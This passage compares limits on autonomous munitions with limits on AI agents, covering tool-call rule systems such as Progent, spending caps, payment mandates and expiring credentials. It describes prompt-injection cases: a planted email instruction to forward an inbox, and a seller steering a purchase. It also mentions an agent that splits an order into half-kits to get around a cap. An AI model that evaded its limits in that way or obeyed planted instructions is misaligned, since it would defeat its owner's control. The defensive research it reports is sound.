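The restriction would reduce one risk and leave others. A radar beside a school is still a military objective by nature, but the harm to the school could make the attack unlawful. The restriction would also have a military disadvantage, because autonomous weapons could not attack troops in ordinary lorries, which would give an enemy a reason to use more of them. Commanders could still attack the lorries with weapons that a person aims, so the disadvantage is greatest where jamming makes that difficult.

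The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text*, called for limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, the same four limits as in an engagement box. Another paragraph would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects".

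By August 2026, the ICRC was objecting that the group's draft report no longer contained the restriction to military objectives by nature, and it proposed a sentence to restore it. It cited the December paragraph as an earlier version of the restriction, although that paragraph doesn't contain the words "by nature". Without those words, "military objects" could be read to include a bus full of soldiers.

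The group adopted its final report by consensus shortly before a United Nations preparatory meeting in September. In November, the convention's review conference gave states two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate a binding one.

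The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected from attack within moments, and a sensor that recognises a human body may not detect the change.

### The tank formation that scatters

Just Security's example of the scattered tanks shows how a limit on specific targets can turn into a limit on a class. The brigade approved an attack on particular tanks, say a column of twelve that an aircraft saw on one road. A drone's camera can recognise a tank, but it can't tell one of the twelve from another tank of the same model. The drones can identify the column by its location and size while it stays together, but once it breaks up, they can check only whether a target is a tank and is in the area.

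The brigade could have worded its approval in several ways:

- **Any tank in the approved area.** The drones can keep searching, but they may attack tanks that arrived later and that nobody in the brigade assessed.
- **Any tank within the distance the column could have covered.** At 20 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away half an hour after the sighting, so the drones would have to search a circle of about 314 km². After an hour, the circle would be four times as large.
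- **Only a group of at least eight tanks within 500 metres of each other.** The drones break off if the column has scattered. The enemy can defeat the attack by scattering, but the drones attack only something that resembles what the brigade approved.
- **Only tanks that an aircraft has tracked without a break since the sighting.** This preserves the original selection, but it needs a working link between the aircraft and the drones.

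According to Just Security, a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original approval, even inside the approved area. The directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group, so a commander who wants to approve only the tanks in the picture must write the third or fourth wording into the mission.

Software agents face the same problem, but a program can identify a file by a code computed from its contents, while a tank has no such code that a drone can read. Suppose a workshop owner looks through 14 invoices in a folder on Monday and tells an agent to pay the invoices in that folder. By the time the agent runs on Tuesday, a stranger has emailed a fifteenth invoice and another program has filed it there, so the instruction now covers all 15. The owner's program can prevent this by recording a digest of each approved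 file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and refusing to pay anything else.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write an agent's limits as rules over its tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The rule also specifies whether the program responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message that lets the agent try something else.

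When the agent makes a call, Progent checks it against the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. The language model has no part in this check, so the result is the same whatever text the model has read.

The instruction "Pay only this supplier, at most $200" translates almost directly into a rule that allows the payment tool when the recipient matches the supplier's account number and the amount is no more than $200. Like any per-action cap, this rule also needs a running total if the owner meant $200 altogether.

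"Do nothing destructive" can't be translated into a limit a machine can check. An engineer could forbid the tool that deletes files, but an agent can also destroy a file by replacing its contents with a blank page. It can cancel a booking, or use a tool meant for corrections to set every count in the stock list to zero. If one of its tools can run any command, nobody can list all the destructive ones. Forbidding deletion would also block useful work, such as removing the agent's own temporary files.

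The usual solution is to replace the broad rule with narrower ones that a program can test. For instance, the agent may delete only files it created during the current task, and may write to the stock list only by adding "on order" lines. The owner can also copy the data before the agent starts, which makes many mistakes reversible without anyone having to define "destructive".

A rule also has to apply to something that has a stable meaning and that a program can check. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks at a certain point on the screen fails when the page layout changes. A rule like "protect the user's interests" still applies after the layout changes, but a program can't test it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages a browser sends to a website. For example, the message that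 posts a comment on issue 745 identifies that action in a form a program can check, whatever the agent clicked to send it.

### Rules written from the task

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write them. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model writes a first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools. The agent may need more access as it learns more, so the model can propose changes after each tool call.

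Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice requests in her email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. These add permissions, so they need approval.
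3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model limits posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies the change automatically.
4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes access to the tool that sends email, Progent treats this as a new permission and asks for approval again.

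An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether a policy change would allow new tool calls. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't, and if it finds one, the change needs approval. Even if the model proposes a bad policy, it can't widen the agent's access by itself.

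Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, a second set of tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both cases, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. The researchers approved every proposed addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo were additions, and the first set of rules alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%.

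These results depend on favourable conditions. On AgentDojo, the researchers allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the agent seldom lacked information. They also left out two attacks that steer a traveller towards another legitimate hotel, because no rule about permitted calls could stop them. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and each addition, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise a malicious address and refuse unrestricted payments.

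*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that the guarantees of an earlier version of Progent are only as good as its rules, and that a malicious tool result could lead the model to loosen them. The solver deals with silent loosening, but it can't detect a first set of rules that was too permissive, because it compares each set only with the one before.

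Other experiments show a greater loss of useful work. *ActGov* (2026) describes a method that derives rules from a collection of ordinary tasks and attacks. Fewer than 0.7% of attacks succeeded whichever language model wrote the rules, but the amount of useful work varied widely. On one set of test tasks, an agent completed 76.7% of the ordinary tasks without any rules, 60.0% with rules derived from similar tasks, and 10.0% with rules derived from a different collection, AgentDojo. ActGov and Progent were tested on different tasks and models, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but they suggest that an owner should test generated rules on the agent's own work before relying on them.

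A figure for blocked attacks therefore means little without one for completed work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can score well on a test of excess access by doing less. The figure also depends on the model. In Progent's tests with no defence in place, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 39.9% against GPT-4o.

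*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test of the rules alone. The test assumes that the agent will cooperate with the attacker and checks whether the rules would let the attack through. A program first checks whether the rules forbid a tool the attack needs, then replays the known attack against the rules. Finally, another language model searches for a different route that the rules permit.

People can also check generated rules by reading them. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a request to summarise Jane Smith's recent doctor's visit produced a rule that the answer must not refer to other patients. The researchers corrected the rules for the first ten tasks by hand and used some of them as examples for the rest. They acknowledge that the generated rules may still be too strict, too loose or missing.

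### The gap between a rule and its purpose

A rule that a machine can check stands in for what the owner or commander wants. The two usually agree, but the rule can allow an action that person would reject or block one they would approve.

| Purpose | What the machine checks | Passes, but defeats the purpose | Fails, but serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money sensibly | At most €400 per order | A €390 gearbox for a tractor that its owner has scrapped | A €420 pump needed before the harvest |
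| Deal with honest suppliers | Four account numbers | A listed supplier bills for parts it never sends | A new supplier has the only pump in stock |
| Destroy the enemy's radar | A signal within tolerance | A friendly unit tests a captured radar | The right radar has its transmitter off |
| Spare civilians in the valley | The box and the 40-minute window | A family shelters beside the radar | The radar has moved to an empty hillside just outside the box |

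Tighter rules reduce the mistakes in the third column but usually increase those in the fourth. A cap of €100 would block the gearbox order, but it would also block half of the workshop's orders. Extra information sometimes reduces both kinds of mistake. If the order tool checks that the job is still open, the gearbox order fails and the pump is unaffected.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of authorization. An agent may hold a valid credential for an action that its user never delegated, so they want a decision at each tool call that takes into account whose authority the agent is using and what led it to make the call. Even with such checks, some bad outcomes would not break any reasonable rule. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a seller tricks an agent into preferring its product over other valid options, and the resulting purchase is the sort the user wanted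 the agent to be able to make.

An agent that looks for ways around its limits, like the one that split the hydraulic pump into half-kits, can widen the gap further, so testers also have to try to get around the rules.

### Handing over what the rules can't settle

Even with measurable limits in place, a rule can't decide some cases well. A person should decide them if that person knows something the program doesn't, has time to think and won't see so many requests that approving them becomes a habit. The €420 pump meets all three conditions. The owner knows about the harvest, the tractor can wait an hour, and such orders come up perhaps twice a month.

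A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "allow" and "refuse", can decide cases that come up too often for a person to review. One does this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by approving actions on the user's behalf. But a classifier's answers are only probably right. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a checker correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%. Even if the errors were random, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better.

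A classifier is therefore safest as a second check after the exact limits, where it can block more calls but can't override a refusal. Its input also matters. Sapien's rules can defer a decision to a language model, but its security test treats that decision as trusted only when the model's input contains nothing an attacker could have written. In the workshop, a classifier judging whether an order is reasonable should see the job sheet and the proposed order, but not the supplier's sales page.

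Sometimes a program can check a model's answer against an independent fact. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SkillFence, which corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings using the user's browsing history and installed apps. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's model selects a bearing for a certain tractor, a program can check the fit in the manufacturer's parts catalogue.

For the munition, the commander makes all of these judgements before launch. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that we can rarely tell from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more. The same munition might be acceptable over a valley that scouts have watched for a week but not over a town.

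The designers also have to decide how the munition handles a doubtful signal. The order tool can refer a doubtful case to the owner, but the munition has nobody to refer it to, so it should treat a doubtful match as no match and keep searching until its window closes.

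## Sizing the area, the budget and the number of actions

Someone has to choose the size of each limit that a program checks. The same code can enforce a box of 25 km² or 100 km², or a budget cap of €400 or €4,000. The right size depends on what could go wrong within the limit, which a commander or an owner can estimate with simple arithmetic.

### Estimating wrongful attacks

Suppose the brigade replaces the radar-homing munition with the camera-carrying kind, which can mistake a crane lorry for a radar vehicle. The expected number of wrongful attacks is roughly:

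area × time × rate at which look-alikes appear × chance of misrecognition

Suppose a hypothetical box measures 10 km by 10 km and stays open for two hours. Crane lorries appear at a rate of 0.05 per km² per hour, and the munition misclassifies 2% of them as the radar. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events with a steady average rate. The chance of no error is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. Halving the sides of the box cuts its area to a quarter, which lowers the expected number to 0.05 and the chance of at least one error to about 5%.

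*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses a similar calculation for munitions that sweep the ground once, multiplying the density of false targets by the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it. The formula doesn't include time because all the false targets are there from the start. A munition that circles over a valley for two hours meets both the lorries already there and those that arrive later. If five crane lorries were parked in the invented box when the window opened, the expected number of wrongful attacks would be 0.3 and the chance of at least one would be 26%.

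A commander can also start from an acceptable chance and calculate the limits on area and time. To keep the chance below 1% at the same rates, the area in km² multiplied by the time in hours must stay below about 10. A 10 km² box could therefore stay open for about an hour, and the original 12 km by 8 km box for about six minutes.

The result is only as accurate as the misrecognition rate and the density of look-alikes used to calculate it. Testers can estimate misrecognition by flying the sensor over realistic terrain on an aircraft that doesn't release the munition. The density of look-alikes depends on the target and the place. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in one for a command van near a motorway junction. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes the density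 from battlefield intelligence, which may be out of date. A commander should therefore repeat the calculation with more pessimistic rates. If a market day brings four times as many crane lorries into the box in the invented example, the chance of a wrongful attack rises from 18% to 55%.

### The cost of a smaller box

A smaller box also makes the munition less likely to find the radar. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be anywhere in the 100 km², and the munition always recognises it. A munition with one warhead ends its search with its first attack, so it destroys the radar only if it reaches it before attacking a look-alike. Jacques's equation puts the probability of this at (1 − e^(−0.2)) / 0.2, or about 91%, which leaves a 9% chance of a wrongful attack. The earlier figure of 18% applies when the box contains no radar to end the search.

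| Box | Chance of reaching the radar | Chance of a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 91% | 9% |
| 25 km², chosen blindly | 24% | 4% |
| 25 km², and scouts know the radar is inside | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Shrinking the box without new information halves the risk but also removes most of the chance of success. Another reconnaissance flight could improve both figures, so the commander should consider one before adjusting the edges of the box.

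### Errors that come together

The Poisson estimate is unsafe when one cause can produce several errors. Ten munitions of the same model might fly over the same crane lorry, each with a 2% chance of attacking it. If their errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one attacks, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that three or more do. If an error in one always occurs in all ten, there is a 2% chance that all ten attack. The expected number of attacks is 0.2 in both cases, so it doesn't show the added risk of many attacks at once.

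Real munitions fall between these extremes. In an example from Jacques, munitions meet three types of harmless object and mistake them for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. The average rate over the mix of objects is 10%. But if one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably one of the more confusing types, and the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises to 14.5%.

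That example covers only one shared cause. A faulty software update could affect every munition in the brigade, and snow could make lorries look different from those in the tests. The number of look-alikes can also rise suddenly. If 100 crane lorries drive into the box in a single convoy, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.2 to 2, and the chance of at least one rises to 86%.

A commander could require a second munition to confirm each target. If the munitions' errors were independent, this would cut a 2% chance of misrecognition to 0.04%, but shared causes of error reduce the benefit. Both munitions also have to recognise the real target. In simulations by Jacques, confirmation raised the chance of mission success from 14% to 38% in a case with frequent false attacks. In a case with few false attacks and a more lethal warhead, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%. He suggests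 planning flight paths so that munitions approach from different directions and are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

### Capping the number of engagements

A hard cap on engagements holds even if the estimates are wrong. If the brigade launches two single-warhead munitions, there can be at most two wrongful attacks, however many lorries arrive and even if the errors are correlated. The cap doesn't make a first error less likely, though, and it limits the number of attacks rather than casualties, so one warhead could still hit a full bus.

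The task can help determine how large the cap should be. If one munition destroys the radar 80% of the time, and hits and misses are independent, the chance of destroying it is 96% with two munitions and about 99% with three. The third adds about three percentage points to the chance of success but raises the maximum number of wrongful attacks from two to three.

The cap is harder to keep when a weapon can attack more than once. Ten drones with four warheads each can make 40 attacks. If they lose contact with one another, they can't keep a shared count, so a commander who wants at most ten attacks has to limit each drone to one.

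### Spending caps

Payment limits work the same way as a cap on engagements. Suppose a purchasing agent has only a $100 limit per payment, and a fault stops it from seeing order confirmations, so it keeps ordering the same part. If it makes 500 payments of $100 in a day, it spends $50,000. A total cap of $1,000 would stop it after ten payments. The owner would then know the worst possible loss without knowing how likely the fault is. The per-payment cap is still worth keeping, but the total cap matters more if the agent can split its purchases.

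A total cap also needs a period, and the period affects the largest possible loss. The workshop's €2,000 a week can add up to €104,000 a year if nobody looks at the orders. If the count resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend €2,000 late on Sunday evening and another €2,000 on Monday morning. A rolling total over the previous seven days prevents this.

The cap also has to cover all payees together. If the workshop's €2,000 applied to each of its four suppliers separately, the agent could spend €8,000 a week. The payments company Dakota explains in its developer documentation that, with per-payee caps, adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend even though nobody has changed an approved amount. Its system therefore refuses a new payee unless the rule also limits the overall amount or number of payments.

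The owner can start with the spending in the busiest normal week and the largest loss the business could absorb. If the workshop never needs more than €1,700 of parts in a week and could survive losing €2,000, the present cap fits. If it could afford to lose only €500, the owner could set a daily cap of €500 and check the orders every evening.

### Caps on computation and tool calls

An agent's owner also pays for the computation that runs the model, so an agent can waste money without buying anything. At each step, the model typically rereads all its working text, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 words, the model reads about 2.5 million words over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100. Some providers charge less for repeated text, but a cap on steps, running time or total computation is still worth setting because an agent stuck in a loop can run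 all night.

A cap on tool calls limits the number of actions, much as a cap on engagements does. A single overall cap doesn't suit most agents, because reading a price is harmless and placing an order isn't. The workshop could allow 200 page views, five orders and three messages to the owner each day. The cap should also count what each call affects, because one call that deletes 1,000 files is worse than 1,000 calls that each read one.

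Telling the agent how much of its allowance is left may help. The earlier proposal for elastic least privilege depends on agents responding to a price, and there is now some evidence that they do. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 tasks, each with several tools that could do the job. When the tool descriptions included a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, both describing authority rather than money, models were less likely to pick an overly powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed that choice until the ordinary tools had failed once. The researchers recommend the labels as a complement to enforced limits.

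### Payment mandates

Payment companies are building limits like these into the messages that agents send when they buy something. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, and Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each has an open form, which sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed form, which covers one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of a pair of trainers by an agent acting alone:

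1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one particular pair from one shop and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. The user reviews and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
3. The shop sends a signed checkout for $199. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
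4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token. The card network may check them too.
5. The shop checks the goods against the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to make all these checks, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere. It also lets a trusted agent provider sign in place of the user. The signature then proves what the provider recorded, which is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than the user's own signature.

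AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions an open payment mandate can contain. The table shows most of them, with values the workshop could use.

| Field | What it limits | Workshop's value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Size of each payment, in one currency | Up to €400 |
| Allowed payees | Who can receive money | The four suppliers |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent can use | The workshop's debit card |
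| Budget | Total across all payments under the mandate | €2,000 |
| Agent recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent can reuse the mandate | On demand, at most 20 times |
| Execution date | Earliest and latest payment dates | Monday to Friday of one week |
| Reference | The checkout mandate that the payment belongs to | The mandate for that week's parts |

The budget field has no period, so the owner would have to sign a new mandate each week. The budget also works only if someone keeps a running total of approved payments. Farigate makes software that verifies mandates, but according to its documentation, the software records the budget and recurrence conditions without yet enforcing them. An owner who relied on it alone would have only a per-payment cap.

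AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, to stop it from using one approval for several purchases. The rule relies on the agent to follow it, so a faulty or hijacked agent could break it.

Units are another possible source of error. The documentation defines the amount range in cents, but its example maximum for that field is 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00 with no stated unit. If one company writes a $200 cap as 20000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the cap becomes 100 times too large. An owner should test a new mandate with a payment just over the cap.

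AP2 protects a purchase only if both sides use it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online orders, AP2's mandates apply only when the business and the agent's platform declare support for them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. In July 2026, the software company Lumar still described adoption as "early pilots" in its *AP2*.

### The card networks' agent tokens

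Card networks put similar limits into the payment credential. The blog post *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that Mastercard's Agentic Tokens tie a card to a specific agent, a range of merchants and a consent policy. Visa has comparable tokens and a separate system for identifying agents. American Express gives registered agents a payment credential only after authenticating the cardholder. In all three systems, the agent never holds the card, and each purchase carries signed proof of its spending cap, permitted merchants and expiry. Visa reports that more than 150 card issuers are testing agent payments.

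### Who bears the loss

A mandate can show that an agent stayed within its limits, but AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who pays when something goes wrong. Mastercard asks on its website whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should cover a mistaken purchase. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes the question as largely unresolved except in cases of straightforward fraud.

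Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* gives the most detailed account, though the company sells services for disputed payments. By default, the merchant pays for a disputed agent purchase unless it wins the dispute, as with other online card payments. For some authenticated transactions, the card issuer bears the fraud loss instead. Visa's October 2026 rules reportedly make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but they set no procedure for disputes about agents. No rule makes the agent's platform liable. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, but Chargeflow found no statement of how that promise affects merchants.

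Disputes are hardest to settle when the purchase passed every check. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent allowed to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" that books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the price is within the limit and the airline has done nothing wrong. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports that Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, Nirav Kamdar, suggested at a conference in India a way to divide such losses. The customer could bear the loss if the mandate was vague, and the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear it if the agent went outside a clear mandate. Under that approach, the traveller would probably pay for the flight.

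Someone also has to find out what the customer authorized. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper approved, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2 protects privacy by sending the list of goods to the merchant and only the payment terms to the payment companies. A shared code links the two records, but version 0.2 doesn't specify how a bank can automatically request the merchant's record. The workshop owner should therefore keep copies of both mandates and the receipts.

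### Borrowing between the two fields

Commanders could keep a running total of risk, as payment systems do for spending. Suppose a brigade approves 20 engagement boxes in a week, each with 0.05 expected wrongful attacks. Each box has a 5% chance of an error, which may look acceptable to the officer who approves it. Together, the 20 boxes have one expected wrongful attack and a 63% chance of at least one. The brigade could set a weekly allowance of expected wrongful attacks and subtract each box's estimate from it. It could also record each box's worst case, which is the number of warheads multiplied by the greatest harm a single warhead could do anywhere in the box.

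People who set payment limits could also ask who else is in the area, as planners of engagement boxes do. An allowlist with one entry may let in 10,000 sellers if that entry is an online marketplace. Suppose a purchasing agent places 40 orders a week there, 5% of the listings it chooses from are counterfeit, and it fails to notice 10% of those. That gives 40 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.2 bad orders a week, the same figure as for the invented box. At €150 an order, the expected loss is €30 a week, while the worst case under the cap is still €2,000. The owner needs the expected loss to decide whether the agent is worth using, and the worst case to decide whether the business could survive a bad week. Errors can cluster here too, because a fraudster who learns which listings the agent prefers can post hundreds like them.

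## Making authority expire

A spending cap limits the purchasing agent's spending, but the owner also needs a way to revoke the agent's authority, and a commander needs a way to revoke the munition's. The owner or commander can send an order to stop, or the authority can end automatically at a set time.

### Why a deadline works without a link

An order to stop can't reach a munition that is out of contact. The main way to withdraw authority from such a machine is an expiry time, which it carries from launch and which needs no message to take effect.

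Gray and Cheriton reached the same conclusion about file servers in *Leases* (1989). They considered a server that lets other computers keep copies of a file and must get their approval before changing the original. If one of those computers crashes, the server could wait forever for its approval, so they put a time limit on each computer's right to approve changes and called this time-limited right a lease. If a computer doesn't answer, the server waits until that computer's lease runs out and then changes the file.

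The length of the lease limits how long unwanted authority can last. Suppose the munition loses contact 15 minutes after launch, and a minute later the brigade learns that a field hospital is moving into the valley. The window closes 65 minutes after launch, so the munition could still attack up to 49 minutes after the news. If the window lasted 20 minutes instead of 40, the munition could attack only up to 29 minutes after the news.

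When the link works, an order to stop takes effect sooner than automatic expiry, so designers often provide both. The GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, provisionally agreed in December 2025 that states should ensure these weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables them automatically. A weapon with only a remote off switch would satisfy that wording, even though the switch would not work once the weapon lost contact.

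### Mines and torpedoes

Rules on expiry for weapons go back to sea mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
- anchored contact mines that don't become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that don't become harmless when they miss

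Only the first rule sets a time limit, which starts when control ends. A commander could write the munition's limit the same way, as 50 minutes from the last radio contact. The window would close at the same time if the link failed after 15 minutes, but ten minutes earlier if the enemy jammed it after five. The other two rules tie expiry to an event. For an agent, the equivalent of the torpedo rule is a payment token that works once.

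For mines that stay anchored, the convention requires only that the parties do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time" and warn shipping when they stop watching them. It applies only if every country in the war is a party. According to the abstract of a later article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied, but it has influenced the customary law on sea mines. Just Security applied the convention's rules to the mining of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and argued that nobody had taken the required precautions, warned shipping or worked to make the mines harmless.

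*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on land mines, sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and for hand-laid ones outside fenced and guarded areas. They must be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it when a part such as the battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

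Of 1,000 activated mines, up to 100 may survive the first deadline and at most one may still work after the second. If 100 timers fail, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of those mines. A mine with a flat battery still contains explosive, so someone has to clear it. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires the two mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

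### Claimed reliability and field counts

The United States has claimed much better reliability than the protocol requires. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, the Department of Defense put the failure rate of its self-destruct mechanism at 1 in 10,000. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the claimed rate, about 12 would have failed. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

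The Department of Defense replied that the draft report contained factual inaccuracies. At least one conflict in the contractor's figures is unexplained. They include 746 anti-tank mines fired by artillery, but the department recorded firing only 432. The comparison is cleaner for the Gator, a mine dropped by aircraft. Forces reported dropping 116,770 Gators, and the contractor found 1,046. Even if every Gator had landed in that one sector, the failure rate would be 0.9%, about 90 times the claimed rate.

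Unreported mines can't explain the gap by themselves, though some of the department's own experts suggested that forces had used many thousands more than they reported. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,977 failures would require nearly 20 million mines, and the entire US stockpile in 1990 held about 19 million. GAO also notes that the department offered no other count and used the contractor's data in its own study.

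A 1998 Army field manual gives a more believable figure, that 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct. At that rate, roughly 2,400 to 5,900 would have failed in the Gulf War. The department's estimate came from 14 years of proving-ground tests, in which none of almost 67,000 mines was left live. On a battlefield, mines land on sand, snow, rocks and slopes, all of which make them less reliable.

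The word "failure" also covers several things. In one test of a different mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but 24 of them had never armed and only one was a dud that could explode. Similarly, the Kuwait count shows that mines didn't self-destruct on time, but it can't be used to test the protocol's figure of 1 in 1,000 because many of them probably had dead batteries. However, some of the contractor's staff thought they saw Gators explode with no obvious trigger more than a year after the war.

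Real deadlines are also less exact than the setting suggests. The manual says that mines set for 4 hours start destroying themselves after 3 hours and 12 minutes, so a commander who needs the minefield for the full four hours should choose a longer setting. Disposal teams allow a margin after the deadline, waiting 22 days before they approach Gator mines, whose longest setting is 15 days.

Doubts about the timers affected how officers used the mines. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said privately that they would never use scattered mines where their own troops operated. Poor records added to the danger. GAO cites an Army report that the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, and that ground units then found themselves inside the minefields. An expiry time does not protect people who enter the area before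 the weapon expires, so they still need to know where it is and when its authority ends.

US policy still depends on reliable timers. In 2020, officials put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in 1 million (The Washington Times, 2020). The Department of War (2025) issued an interim policy in December 2025 that permits only mines with both mechanisms, designed to self-destruct within 30 days, and orders checks on the stockpile's reliability. The Stimson Center, a research institute, objects that the stocks date from 1997 or earlier and that their failure rates at that age are often unknown.

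The interim policy also lets the services buy systems that someone can switch on remotely and switch off when the threat has passed. These systems again depend on a link, and if the enemy jams it while a system is on, the system stays on unless it also has a timer.

### Tokens, cloud credentials and leases

In software, the service that receives a request can check the deadline. Many web services use OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that allows two kinds of token. An agent sends an access token, which often lasts about an hour, with each request. It sends a refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, in exchange for a new access token.

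When an owner cancels an agent's access, the issuer refuses the next refresh, but the agent's current access token may keep working until it expires. In a common arrangement, the supplier's ordering service checks that token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it doesn't detect the cancellation. If the agent gets a one-hour access token at 10:00 and the owner cancels at 10:10, the agent can keep ordering until 11:00. A service can close this gap by checking every request with the issuer, but then it can't take orders when the issuer is down.

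Cloud providers issue temporary credentials for the same reason. On Amazon Web Services, a program can take on a "role" for between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with one hour as the default. The program can't extend the credential and has to request a new one.

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, attaches a lease to many of them. It can create a database account for one agent and delete the account when the lease ends. But this expiry depends on Vault being able to reach the database. An engineer can avoid that dependence by also setting an end date for the account in the database itself.

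An expiry date may not end access that is already open. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, checks a password's end date only at login, so an agent that logs in at 17:59 and keeps the connection open can continue working after an 18:00 deadline. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking each access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. The same reasoning supports checking expiry at each access.

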